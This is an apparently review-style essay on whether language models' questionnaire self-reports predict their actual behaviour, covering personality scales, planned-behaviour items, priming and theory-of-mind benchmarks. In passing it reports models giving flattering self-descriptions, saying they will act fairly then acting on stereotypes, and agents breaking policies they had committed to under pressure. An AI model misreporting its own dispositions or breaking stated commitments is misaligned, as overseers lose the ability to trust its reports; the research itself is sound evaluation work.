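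All these questionnaires were written for people, so their failure might show only that human traits are the wrong way to describe language models. Contreras tested this in March 2026 by giving the 300 items about chatbot habits to 25 models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their answers produced five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for each.

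To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies to each from every model. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The judges' ratings of the models correlated with the human ratings at .51 on average, so the ratings reflected real differences. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09.

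Human ratings are noisy, so Contreras estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. To correct for unreliability, Contreras then divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the two measures being correlated.

| Self-reported quality | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of the ratings | Corrected correlation |
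|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

Verbosity is the only quality for which correcting for noise in the ratings makes much difference. Self-reported verbosity correlated with the ratings at .40, but the ratings are so noisy that even a perfect questionnaire would reach only about .56. Dividing .40 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of .71. This estimate is no more certain than the observed one, whose 95% interval runs from −.18 to .70. Dividing the ends of that interval by .56 gives −.32 and 1.25, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote, with a correlation of .12. It may be better at predicting disclaimers and offers of further help, which several of the verbosity items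 cover.

Guardedness looks like the clearest case of self-reports failing to predict behaviour, since people rated it most reliably, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly above average. However, most of the 20 requests gave a model little reason to be cautious. On the four that Contreras matched to guardedness, the correlation was .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. That is too uncertain to count as a success, but it weakens the case for calling guardedness a failure.

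The AI judges could have given false reassurance about the questionnaire. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the AI ratings but at only .18 with the human ratings. The difference was just significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons across the five scales. Still, a developer who checks a questionnaire only against an AI judge may be measuring an idea of good assistance that the judge and the tested model share.

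### How much noise can hide

A defender of questionnaires could object that these studies are too small and their measures too noisy to show that a link is missing. The objection is partly right, as an example shows. Suppose that the true correlation between a model's self-reported caution and its cautious behaviour is .50, which would be impressive by the standards of human psychology. The questionnaire has a reliability of .93 and the behaviour ratings have one of .60, close to the best in Contreras's study. The correlation a researcher should expect to see is

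.50 × √(.93 × .60) = .37.

Suppose the researcher tests 25 models and finds a correlation, r, of exactly .37. To get a 95% interval, the researcher first converts r to a quantity whose random error is roughly bell-shaped, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here is 0.39. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 1/√22 = 0.21. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z from −0.03 to 0.81, which converts back to a correlation between −.03 and .67.

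The interval includes zero, so the researcher would have to report a non-significant result even though the true correlation is .50. This would happen in slightly more than half of such studies. An 80% chance of detecting the link would require about 54 models. Contreras gives a figure of about 50 for a correlation of .40. Detecting an observed correlation of .20, which broad traits rarely exceed in people, would take nearly 200. Even these figures are too low, because the calculations assume that the models are independent, and models from one developer often share training data and methods.

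Even allowing for noise, Contreras's study rules out a strong link across all five qualities. The average correlation across the five scales was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18, a tighter estimate than any single scale gives. Given the reliabilities in the table, a true correlation of .50 on every scale should have produced an average of about .33, which is above this interval. A weak link is still possible, since a true correlation of .20 would have produced an average of about .13.

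Jung and colleagues dropped one model that did not follow the task instructions, which left 16. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about .50 in either direction to be significant, so we can conclude little from their weak correlations. The strong negative correlations are harder to dismiss, because unreliable measures pull a correlation towards zero but don't reverse its sign. Chance can still reverse it in a small sample.

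A response bias can also create a spurious link between questionnaire answers and behaviour in a task. Meyer and colleagues point out that a model may prefer the option labelled B whatever it contains. If B is always the risky choice, the model will appear to seek risk. Similarly, if the questionnaire and the task both ask for a number, a model that favours high numbers could agree with statements about taking risks and also turn over many cards, even if it has no attitude to risk. Careful researchers therefore swap the options in the task as well as reversing items in the questionnaire.

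### Scenarios that track traits in people

Another possible explanation is that the tasks don't bring out the trait even in people. To address this, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tried the scenarios in *ActTraitBench* on people. Each scenario targets one narrow part of a Big Five trait. In one, participants are buying a plain but functional cup for 99 points and can pay up to 99 more for an "Artistic Upgrade Pack" that adds a painting, a poem or music. They name a price for the pack and explain it in about 50 words. A higher price is taken to indicate greater sensitivity to art.

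The researchers compared people's decisions in the scenarios with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and rewrote or replaced scenarios that showed no significant link. After three rounds they had 11 scenarios. The rank correlations ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness, based on 94 people for most scenarios and 47 for two. Some of these correlations are probably too high, because the researchers kept the scenarios that showed a significant link and did not retest them on new people.

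Yang and colleagues then gave the scenarios and the questionnaire to 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored each decision and explanation from 1 to 5. In a check on 200 responses, 98.5% of its scores were within one point of the typical human rating. The researchers converted its scores to the human scale by matching percentiles, so that a score higher than 80% of GPT-5.4's scores became the questionnaire score higher than 80% of people's.

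They did not correlate the two sets of scores. Instead, they calculated what they call the knowledge-decision gap:

gap = average over runs of [(1/5) × Σ (K − D)²],

where K is the questionnaire score for a trait, D is the decision score, and the sum covers the five traits. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average differences were 0.39 for extraversion, 0.29 for agreeableness, 1.31 for conscientiousness, −0.71 for neuroticism and −0.02 for openness. Squaring and averaging them gives 0.49. The published figure is 0.505, because the researchers squared the differences in each run before averaging the runs.

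People had a gap of 0.445 between their questionnaire and scenario scores, which corresponds to a difference of about two-thirds of a point per trait. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest, at 2.170, or about one and a half points per trait. Neuroticism contributed a lot to the models' gaps. All but one of the models reported less of it than their decisions showed, and GLM-5 scored 1.08 on the questionnaire but 3.39 in the scenarios. This fits the tendency of models to give flattering answers about themselves.

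The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had the lowest gap, 0.189, which was smaller than the gap for people. This may not show consistent traits, because its questionnaire scores were all between 3.00 and 3.17 and most of its decision scores were also near the middle of the scale. Scores near the middle will be close to each other even if they don't reflect a trait. Among the larger Qwen3 models, the gap grew with size, from 0.234 at 8 billion parameters to 1.541 at 235 billion. The largest was a reasoning version, so size may not be the cause. But the increase is evidence against the hope, raised by the results of Han and colleagues, that models will become more consistent simply by getting larger.

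The size of the gap between questionnaire and decision scores does not show how well the questionnaire predicts decisions. If every model reported exactly 1.5 points less neuroticism than it showed, the gap for that trait would be 2.25, yet the questionnaire would rank the models perfectly, and a developer could correct the scores by adding 1.5. In the published averages for the 14 models, questionnaire and decision scores correlate at .45 for conscientiousness, .08 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. With so few models, only a correlation beyond about .53 in either direction would be significant. The scores give no sign of a consistent link, although the sample is too small to exclude one.

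Personas had more effect here than in the conformity task. Yang and colleagues told the models to be high on a trait, with a target score of 4, or low, with a target of 2. For 12 of the 14 models, the decisions were further from the targets than the self-reports were. But a model that ignored the persona and kept the same decision score throughout would miss the two targets by at least 1 point on average. The actual misses ranged from 0.32 to 0.92, so every model's decisions moved at least somewhat towards the persona. One reason may be that the judge scored each model's explanation along with its number, and a model told to play an art lover can easily write an explanation that fits the role.

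The researchers also tried to narrow the gap with a prompt that made the model answer three questions before deciding: what its personality traits were, which of them the situation involved, and how it should act to be consistent. The average gap across 13 models fell from 1.130 to 0.892. It fell for 12 models and rose by a quarter for Qwen3 8B. The researchers ran each model only once with the prompt and once without.

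Much of the improvement may come from reminding the model of its persona. In a comparison on seven models, the reminder alone reduced the gap by 0.330, while the full set of questions reduced it by 0.416. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the gap. The prompt could help a developer who wants a chatbot to stay in character, but it does not improve the original questionnaire's predictive validity, because it changes the behaviour to fit the self-description.

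### Answers that stand in for actions

Most of the "behaviour" in these studies is a text answer to a described situation. In the card task, the model names a number but never turns over a card, so it can't take more risks after a lucky run or stop after a bad result. In the cup scenario, it spends points that it can't exchange for anything. These tasks are more like questionnaires than their names suggest, and some use the same answer format, a single number on a scale.

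A link between a model's questionnaire answers and its short answers on a task would not show that the trait carries over to work with real consequences. But a missing link is more worrying than it would be if the task were very different from the questionnaire, because the model is inconsistent even between two kinds of short answer. Contreras found such an inconsistency within the questionnaire itself, where the models rated statements and also chose what they would do in 60 short scenarios about the same habits. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

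The reference letters, housing advice and everyday replies are better because they are things a user could receive, but they still aren't goal-directed tests. A prejudiced model can finish a reference letter, and it gets no sign that a biased one has harmed anybody. To test caution with a goal-directed task, a researcher could give a model a budget and a target to reach over many steps, make reckless choices likely to cause losses, and judge the model's caution from the record of its actions.

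## Matching the questions to the behaviour and separating the conversations

Broad questionnaires fail to predict what models do, possibly because their questions are too general. Mischel found in 1968 that broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, so it is not very surprising that Han and colleagues could not predict a model's card-playing from its Big Five scores. A fairer test would include questions about the card game. Even the items Contreras wrote for chatbots describe general tendencies rather than what a model will do in one task.

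### Asking about one act

Psychologists have a well-developed method for asking about particular acts, based on Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. The theory treats a person's intention as the immediate cause of an act. *The Theory of Planned Behavior* (Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt, 2020) describes three influences on that intention. *Attitude* is how good or bad the person thinks the act would be, *subjective norm* is the social pressure they feel to do it or not, and *perceived control* is how able they feel to do it. People then carry out their intentions when they get the chance, provided they have enough actual control. A patient recovering from surgery, for example, may intend to exercise but be too weak.

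In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen tells researchers to define the behaviour by its target, action, context and time before they write any items. His example is exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. Each item repeats that wording. Patients rate whether doing this would be good or bad, whether people important to them approve, whether they are confident they can do it, and whether they intend to. Three months later, the researcher asks whether they exercised as described.

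Kocielnik and colleagues had models rate their intention "to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" in a named card game over the next 20 rounds. They also compared play in that game with Big Five traits, including neuroticism, which has far less specific items such as "worries a lot". That item doesn't mention a game or a time period, and someone who worries a lot might still play boldly.

In people, questions about a specific behaviour predict it better than questions about general traits. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 185 studies and found an average correlation of .47 between intention and later behaviour. A correlation of that size would get about 74% of yes-or-no forecasts right, compared with 60% for a trait that correlates at .20. But the figure partly reflects how people describe their own behaviour. Intention and perceived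 control together correlated at .55 with self-reported behaviour, and at .44 with behaviour that researchers observed or took from records. Since researchers observe what a model does, the fair benchmark for models is somewhat below .47.

### The experiment and its scoring

In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues published a test of this method on 11 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. The test used versions of Han and colleagues' card, bias, calibration and conformity tasks.

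The experiments differed in three ways. The questionnaire was either the Big Five Inventory or one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire, with its answers still in view, or in a new one. The runs used either 27 settings with small changes in temperature, random seed and system prompt, or 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower. No prompt told the model to act consistently with its answers.

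Each task had two policies, and each planned-behaviour questionnaire covered one of them. In the card task, the policies were a loss-averse strategy and a gain-seeking strategy. In the conformity task, they were using independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The models rated their attitude, perceived control and intention for each policy. Because a model has no "people important to me", the researchers replaced those people's approval with a feeling of outside expectation when measuring the subjective norm.

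They then scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the policy in its questionnaire, and correlated this score with its ratings across about 54 runs (27 settings for each of two policies). In a shared conversation, the average correlation was .40 on the three tasks that involve deliberate choices. Attitude correlated with behaviour at .67 in the calibration task, and intention did so at .47 in the conformity task and .22 in the card task. No Big Five trait had an average correlation above .07 on these tasks. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three gave a significant correlation, and one of those was in the expected direction.

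The average of .40 is close to the human benchmark, but the human figure measures whether people with stronger intentions act on them more, while the model figure depends heavily on the difference between the two policies. If a model never gives in to the user, its behaviour fits the independence policy perfectly and the deference policy not at all. If it also rates independence 7 and deference 2 in every run, the correlation is 1, even though neither its ratings nor its behaviour ever changed. Its words and actions do agree, but this is one instance of agreement rather than 54. The researchers' plots for the conformity, calibration and bias tasks show two separate clusters, one for each policy. The card task was the only one where ratings and behaviour also rose together within a policy.

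The choice of ratings also matters. Before looking at intention, the researchers matched each task with the part of the theory that seemed most relevant. Perceived control correlated with behaviour at only .14 in the card task, and subjective norm at .19 in the conformity task. Correlations also differed greatly between models, averaging .75 across all four tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

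The Big Five scores were unlikely to predict behaviour in this comparison because they varied mostly at random. A model answered the inventory once per setting, with no opposing policies to create differences. When the researchers repeated the inventory in a new conversation with the same settings, the two sets of scores for each trait correlated at only .01 to .10. The personas did make openness scores repeatable, with a correlation of .61, but openness still correlated at no more than .21 with behaviour in the tasks where the researchers report it. This is better evidence against the Big Five, though it concerns only one trait.

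None of this shows whether the Big Five can distinguish one model from another. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports may help developers choose between models, and models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards. But this was one of only two significant results among eight comparisons, which covered just 11 models. The other, between openness and implicit bias, went against the researchers' prediction.

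### What separate conversations changed

A developer who screens a model with a questionnaire will normally use the model in other conversations, so the planned-behaviour results matter most when the model can't see its earlier answers. The table's first two columns of figures give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show how well each measure's results in the shared conversations matched its results in the separate ones under the same settings.

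| Task and self-report | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (attitude) | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Conformity (intention) | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Cards (intention) | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The link between self-report and behaviour disappeared in the conformity task but mostly remained in the calibration task, where the average correlation was .53. That average depends on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven other models had .15 or less. Kocielnik and colleagues also treat the calibration result as provisional because the two calibration policies are not opposites. A model can match its confidence to its accuracy and also keep its confidence steady.

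Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Claude's fell from .75 in a shared conversation to .65, while Llama's rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3 235B's fell from .72 to −.14, so a developer who tested it only with its answers in view would have greatly overestimated its consistency.

The implicit-bias result stayed negative. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the theory to fail here because it concerns deliberate acts, while the task is meant to measure automatic associations. They compare the negative correlation to a human pattern in which people who try to suppress a bias still show it, sometimes more strongly. The scoring may be a simpler explanation, because a model that endorses unbiased sorting, rejects quick intuitive sorting and then sorts words by stereotype in both cases will produce a strong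 negative correlation. When the researchers compared matched runs under the two policies, the correlation became weakly positive (.16). So the models often said they would sort fairly and then did not, but there is little reason to think that stronger statements led to more bias.

### An answer in view or a common cause

If a model takes the questionnaire and does the task in the same conversation, a positive correlation between its answers and its behaviour has two possible explanations. One is *priming*, in which earlier text in the conversation influences what the model does later. A model that has just written that it intends to use its own judgement may then do so. The other is a *common cause*, in which training has given the model a lasting disposition, such as independence, that shapes both its answers and its actions. Only a common cause would let the answers predict behaviour in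 a separate conversation that doesn't include the questionnaire.

The researcher can help distinguish between the two explanations by removing the questionnaire. The behaviour should stay much the same if a disposition produces it, but should change if the questionnaire steers it, even if the model would still give the same answers about itself.

In the conformity task, the models' self-reports were fairly stable but their behaviour changed with the questionnaire, which is strong evidence of priming. They switched to the user's opinion on almost none of the dilemmas after a questionnaire about independent judgement, on 43% after one about deferring, and on 55% without a questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed most, from almost never switching with the independence questionnaire in view to switching on most dilemmas without it.

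The card task shows priming too. Models turned over an average of 8.1 cards after the loss-averse questionnaire, 18.9 after the gain-seeking one and 8.9 with no questionnaire. Apparently they were already cautious, and the gain-seeking questionnaire made them bolder. Behaviour in the bias task hardly changed, which suggests that it comes from training. But stable behaviour isn't enough to make a self-report useful, because the models' answers about their bias were usually wrong.

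The stability figures also give a rough upper limit on the correlation the researchers could have found across conversations. By the standard formula for unreliable measures, a perfect underlying link in the calibration task would produce a correlation of about √(.81 × .45) = .60, close to the observed .53. For the card task, the limit is only √(.23 × .41) = .31, so the observed .12 is inconclusive and could reflect a moderate underlying link. These limits are approximate because each pair of behaviour scores came from one run with a questionnaire in view and one without.

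Even a Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention any policy, can change behaviour. With the questionnaire in the conversation, models turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9 and gave in to the user on 17% of dilemmas instead of 55%, but their word-sorting barely changed. A researcher who gives the questionnaire and then runs the task in the same conversation is therefore not measuring the model's usual behaviour.

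It is unclear whether the questions or the model's own answers influence its behaviour. In the conformity task, a larger difference between a model's intentions for the two policies was not associated with a larger difference in its behaviour (correlation −.02). This suggests that much of the influence came from the wording of the questions. A researcher could test this by leaving the questions in view but deleting the answers or replacing them with the opposite ones.

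A statement about the next action probably has a stronger effect. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that AI agents stated with the actions they then took. When the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, Anthropic's Haiku acted differently in 0.7% of cases and Google's Flash-Lite in 1.8%. When software had to extract the decisions from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% and 22.0%, mostly because of extraction errors. It is useful that agents carry out what they have just decided, but this is weak evidence of what they will decide later.

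### Personas steadied the answers

A possible objection to the test with separate conversations is that small changes in temperature and system prompt don't give a model an identity that lasts from one conversation to the next. The personas were meant to provide such an identity, since the same description appeared in both conversations.

The answers became steadier, with the correlation between a model's stated intentions in the two conversations rising from .53 to .67. But the link with behaviour did not recover for any of the nine models that had lost it, and it weakened in the two that had kept it, from .65 to .40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from .66 to .50 for Llama 3.3 70B. The average correlation fell from .53 to .38 in the calibration task and rose from −.07 to .09 in the conformity task, still close to zero.

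Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a company could give its chatbots distinct personas and end up with chatbots that describe themselves differently but behave alike. The warning is sensible, but many of the personas were a weak test of it. Having been a discus thrower, for example, has little bearing on how much someone defers to others about a moral dilemma. A stubborn or easily led persona might have changed both the model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour.

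### When a cheap self-report is worth using

The first step is to decide which behaviour matters and write the questions about it. Suppose a company wants to know whether a purchasing agent will exceed its budget when it is about to miss a deadline. The questions should mention the budget, the purchases and the deadline, and should cover both exceeding the budget and accepting the delay. If the model agrees with both, the company can't tell from its answers which it would do.

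The answers also have to vary. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked agents to commit to following a policy before putting them under pressure to break it. Every agent committed strongly in every run, but GLM still broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. Because all the commitments were strong, they could not be used to predict in which runs an agent would break the policy. The researchers suggest asking what the policy requires in a specific scenario, though they did not test whether this would work better.

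The company should then run the task several times in new conversations without the questionnaire. If the model's behaviour changes unpredictably between runs under the same conditions, no earlier answer can predict it well. If the behaviour is stable, the company can ask the questions in separate conversations and check whether the answers match it. This comparison requires real variation between models or between versions of the task. If a model always says it will keep to the budget and always does, the match is useful evidence but counts as only one observation.

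Putting a questionnaire in the same conversation as the task may still be useful for changing behaviour. Questions about independent judgement almost eliminated switching in the conformity task, so a developer could try them as a prompt to reduce flattery. The developer would then have to keep the questions in the conversation during real use, and could not treat the improved behaviour as evidence of how the model acts without them.

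All this checking reduces the savings that made self-reports attractive. Kocielnik and colleagues spent only about $200 running the models for their entire experiment, including the behavioural tasks. When a task is that cheap, it makes more sense to test the behaviour directly. A self-report is worth using when the behaviour is expensive or dangerous to test often, as long as the behaviour is known in advance, is stable across conversations, and has already been predicted by the same model's answers in separate conversations. Only two of the 11 models showed such a link across the four tasks, so a developer should assume there is none until a test finds one, and should test again when a new version replaces the model.

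## Asking what someone believes, then requiring action on it

A model may show an ability such as theory of mind by answering correctly about Sally, yet not act on its answer. Comparing its results on the marble story and, say, a negotiation game can't show whether it would, because the two differ in length, subject and difficulty. The researcher needs several tasks about the same situation.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, asked three questions about each of their stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A researcher could add a fourth task, in which the model has to act:

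- State the belief: is Mary aware of the mould?
- Predict the behaviour: will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judge the behaviour: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?
- Act: the model works in the shop and has to stop Mary and Tom from buying mouldy crisps. It can send one message. Tom has already looked inside his can, but Mary hasn't.

In the last task the model should write to Mary, because Tom will put his can back anyway. A second version, in which Mary has looked and Tom hasn't, would catch a model that always writes to Mary.

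*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind includes stating what others believe and predicting what they will do, while functional theory of mind means adapting one's own actions to others' behaviour. Stating Mary's belief and predicting her behaviour are literal tasks, and choosing whom to warn is a functional one. Judging Mary is harder to place because the model has to apply her belief but has no goal of its own.

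### Three questions about one story

*SimpleToM* has 1,147 two-sentence stories on topics such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws and the contents of locked phones. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer, for example, that a person can't see through a Pringles can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that passed two checks. Three human checkers all had to agree that the person would not know the key fact, and that one of the two possible actions fitted only someone who knew it and the other only someone who didn't.

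The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Belief | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

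All five models nearly always answered correctly that the person was unaware, then did much worse on the other two questions. People who answered 150 of the questions were far more consistent. GPT-4o and Claude scored well below chance on the judgement question, so they were making a systematic error rather than guessing. They mostly answered that Mary was wrong to buy the mouldy crisps, as if she had known about the mould.

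Reasoning step by step did not necessarily help. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o did not consider that the neighbour couldn't see the snake. It reasoned that because the snake was dangerous, the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control.

"Reasonable" is ambiguous, and a model might take the question to be about the purchase rather than about Mary. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and accuracy never exceeded 30%. The low scores are therefore unlikely to result from the phrasing of one question.

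The belief question has a more serious flaw. The person is unaware in every story, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that usually answers "no" would score very well. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8%, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%, which is hard to explain as a difference in understanding. Gu and colleagues defend using only unaware characters with the usual argument for false-belief tasks. That argument holds for any single story, but detecting a model that gives the same answer every time requires a mixture of aware and unaware characters.

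### What a reminder adds

Gu and colleagues then looked for prompts that would close the gap. One prompt reminded the model of its own answer to the belief question before asking about behaviour. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved less and still got 42.2% of the judgements right. A general instruction to think step by step left all three models they tried below 40% on judgement. When the instruction also told the models to think carefully about what each person is aware of, they scored between 78% and 87%.

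With both the reminder and the more specific instruction, Claude scored 96.9% on behaviour and 96.5% on judgement. Its average was 97.1%, including its original 97.9% on belief. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each averaged about 94.5%.

The result partly supports the view that Claude already had the ability and had failed to use it. Once the prompt included "Mary is not aware of the mould", Claude could work out that she would pay and that nobody should blame her. But the prompts also told Claude which fact about Mary mattered, and noticing this unprompted is a large part of theory of mind. Gu and colleagues treat the need for such specific guidance as evidence of fragility, and the high scores mainly as a sign that their questions have clear answers.

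A later experiment shows how much a hint can raise a model's score. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev scored 65.0% on 200 *SimpleToM* behaviour questions. Adding the belief question to the prompt, without any answer, raised this to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. Replacing Jev's answer with a fixed "No" also gave 88.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from mentioning awareness, and the rest did not depend on Jev working out anything about the particular story. Claude may have used its reminder differently, but showing that would require the same check. A general measure of unused ability has to avoid giving the model part of the solution in this way.

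The stories remain difficult for some newer models. On 891 *SimpleToM* questions, Chung and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna got 49.7% right and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 67.0%. But GPT-3.5 got 55.2%, compared with an average of 24.4% in the original study, so the choice of questions and the prompt format can change these scores a lot.

### Forecasting a conversation from a state of mind

A model that sees the whole story when it predicts behaviour can be misled by the story's facts, as GPT-4o was by the snake. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity, but withheld them when the models predicted behaviour. In the first task, models read an excerpt of about 200 words and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or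 trust. In the second, they read only a description of all six and chose which of four continuations fitted it. Without the conversation, they could not simply pick the continuation that stayed on topic.

GPT-5 scored 93–95% on the first task, depending on the type of conversation, but 15–17% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98–99% on the first and 80–87% on the second. The other 12 models all scored below 40% on the second task, some as low as 5%.

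Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can infer a mental state but not use it. That inability alone probably doesn't explain scores so far below chance. A model that couldn't use the description would still get about a quarter of the items right by guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written these options to resemble the right one closely. When the researchers replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, the models' scores rose by 44 to 83 percentage points. The researchers attribute the rise to shortcuts, since an unrelated passage is easy to reject by its topic. This is plausible, but the original options may also have differed in ways that the description didn't cover. The professional checkers found it harder to confirm the right option than to reject the wrong ones, and only 54% of the items passed the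 checks.

A professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 items in a sample of the surviving items, which is good evidence that the items have correct answers. One of the researchers, an experienced assessor of such conversations, scored 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. So both a specialist and a model can do the task, but 20 counselling items are weak evidence about what other models' low scores mean.

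The second task in *DialToM*, forecasting what somebody else will say, tests literal theory of mind under the definition the paper borrows from Riemer and colleagues, although the paper calls the task functional. Like the *SimpleToM* questions, it is a questionnaire-style probe that requires a further inference, and the model has no goal to achieve.

### Predicting Rock and failing to play Paper

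Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always played the same move, such as Rock. After a few rounds, the models predicted almost every time that the opponent would play Rock. But several kept choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often, even though Paper would have won every round.

The researchers measured literal theory of mind by the percentage of correct predictions, and functional theory of mind by *regret*, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible against that particular opponent:

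regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the player's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best possible player would have got. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against constant Rock, always playing Paper earns 1 per round and has no regret. Mixing the three moves equally earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

To link the two measures, the researchers also calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If this regret is much lower than the model's own, the model is predicting well and playing badly. The table compares three language models with a simple learning program that records what each move has earned.

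| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 and Mixtral would have done far better by acting on their own predictions. Mixtral showed the same gap in two other repeated games: the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Using all three games made it less likely that the models lost because of a general reluctance to beat an opponent.

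The distilled DeepSeek model in the last row, a smaller model trained to reason step by step, showed the reverse pattern. It played slightly better than the learning program although more than a third of its predictions were wrong. A developer who had screened it with prediction questions would have rejected a good player. The model was much less dependable against partners that responded to its moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with such a partner, it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program.

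The learning program's success also shows that the simplest version of the game requires little theory of mind, since a player can learn that Paper keeps winning without thinking about its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves and don't require an inner model of anyone's beliefs. Their measure is useful to anyone who wants an assistant that adapts to people, but low regret against an opponent that always plays Rock is not evidence that a model can attribute beliefs.

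### Objections to the test

Llama 2's play could be defended as correct, because mixing the three moves equally is the game-theoretic equilibrium of Rock, Paper, Scissors and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues answer that equilibrium play protects against the worst possible opponent, while an assistant has to deal with the people and programs it meets. They concede that equilibrium play may be right when every player is an AI system. Their answer is convincing for this game, because a player whose opponent has chosen Rock for 50 rounds risks very little by trying Paper.

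Another objection is that many users want only a prediction and will make the decision themselves. The researchers agree that literal theory of mind is enough for some of these uses, but point out that such users would often welcome a recommended action too. A third objection is that training a model on the games would easily fix its play. They agree, but reply that companies don't retrain a model for each customer, so the model has to adapt from the conversation alone.

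The researchers also defend calling existing benchmarks "broken", arguing that high prediction scores could lead someone to give a model dangerous responsibilities. The word is a little too strong, because a benchmark of belief questions can still measure how well a model answers such questions. The mistake is treating its score as a forecast of how the model will act.

### A household with secrets

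A repeated game with two or three moves is very different from the work an assistant does with other people. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) moved the test to a simulated house, where two or more agents, all controlled by language models, have to put objects in the right places and open or close furniture. Each agent can't enter certain rooms, can send only a few messages, and has private information, called secrets. In many tasks, it can message only certain partners.

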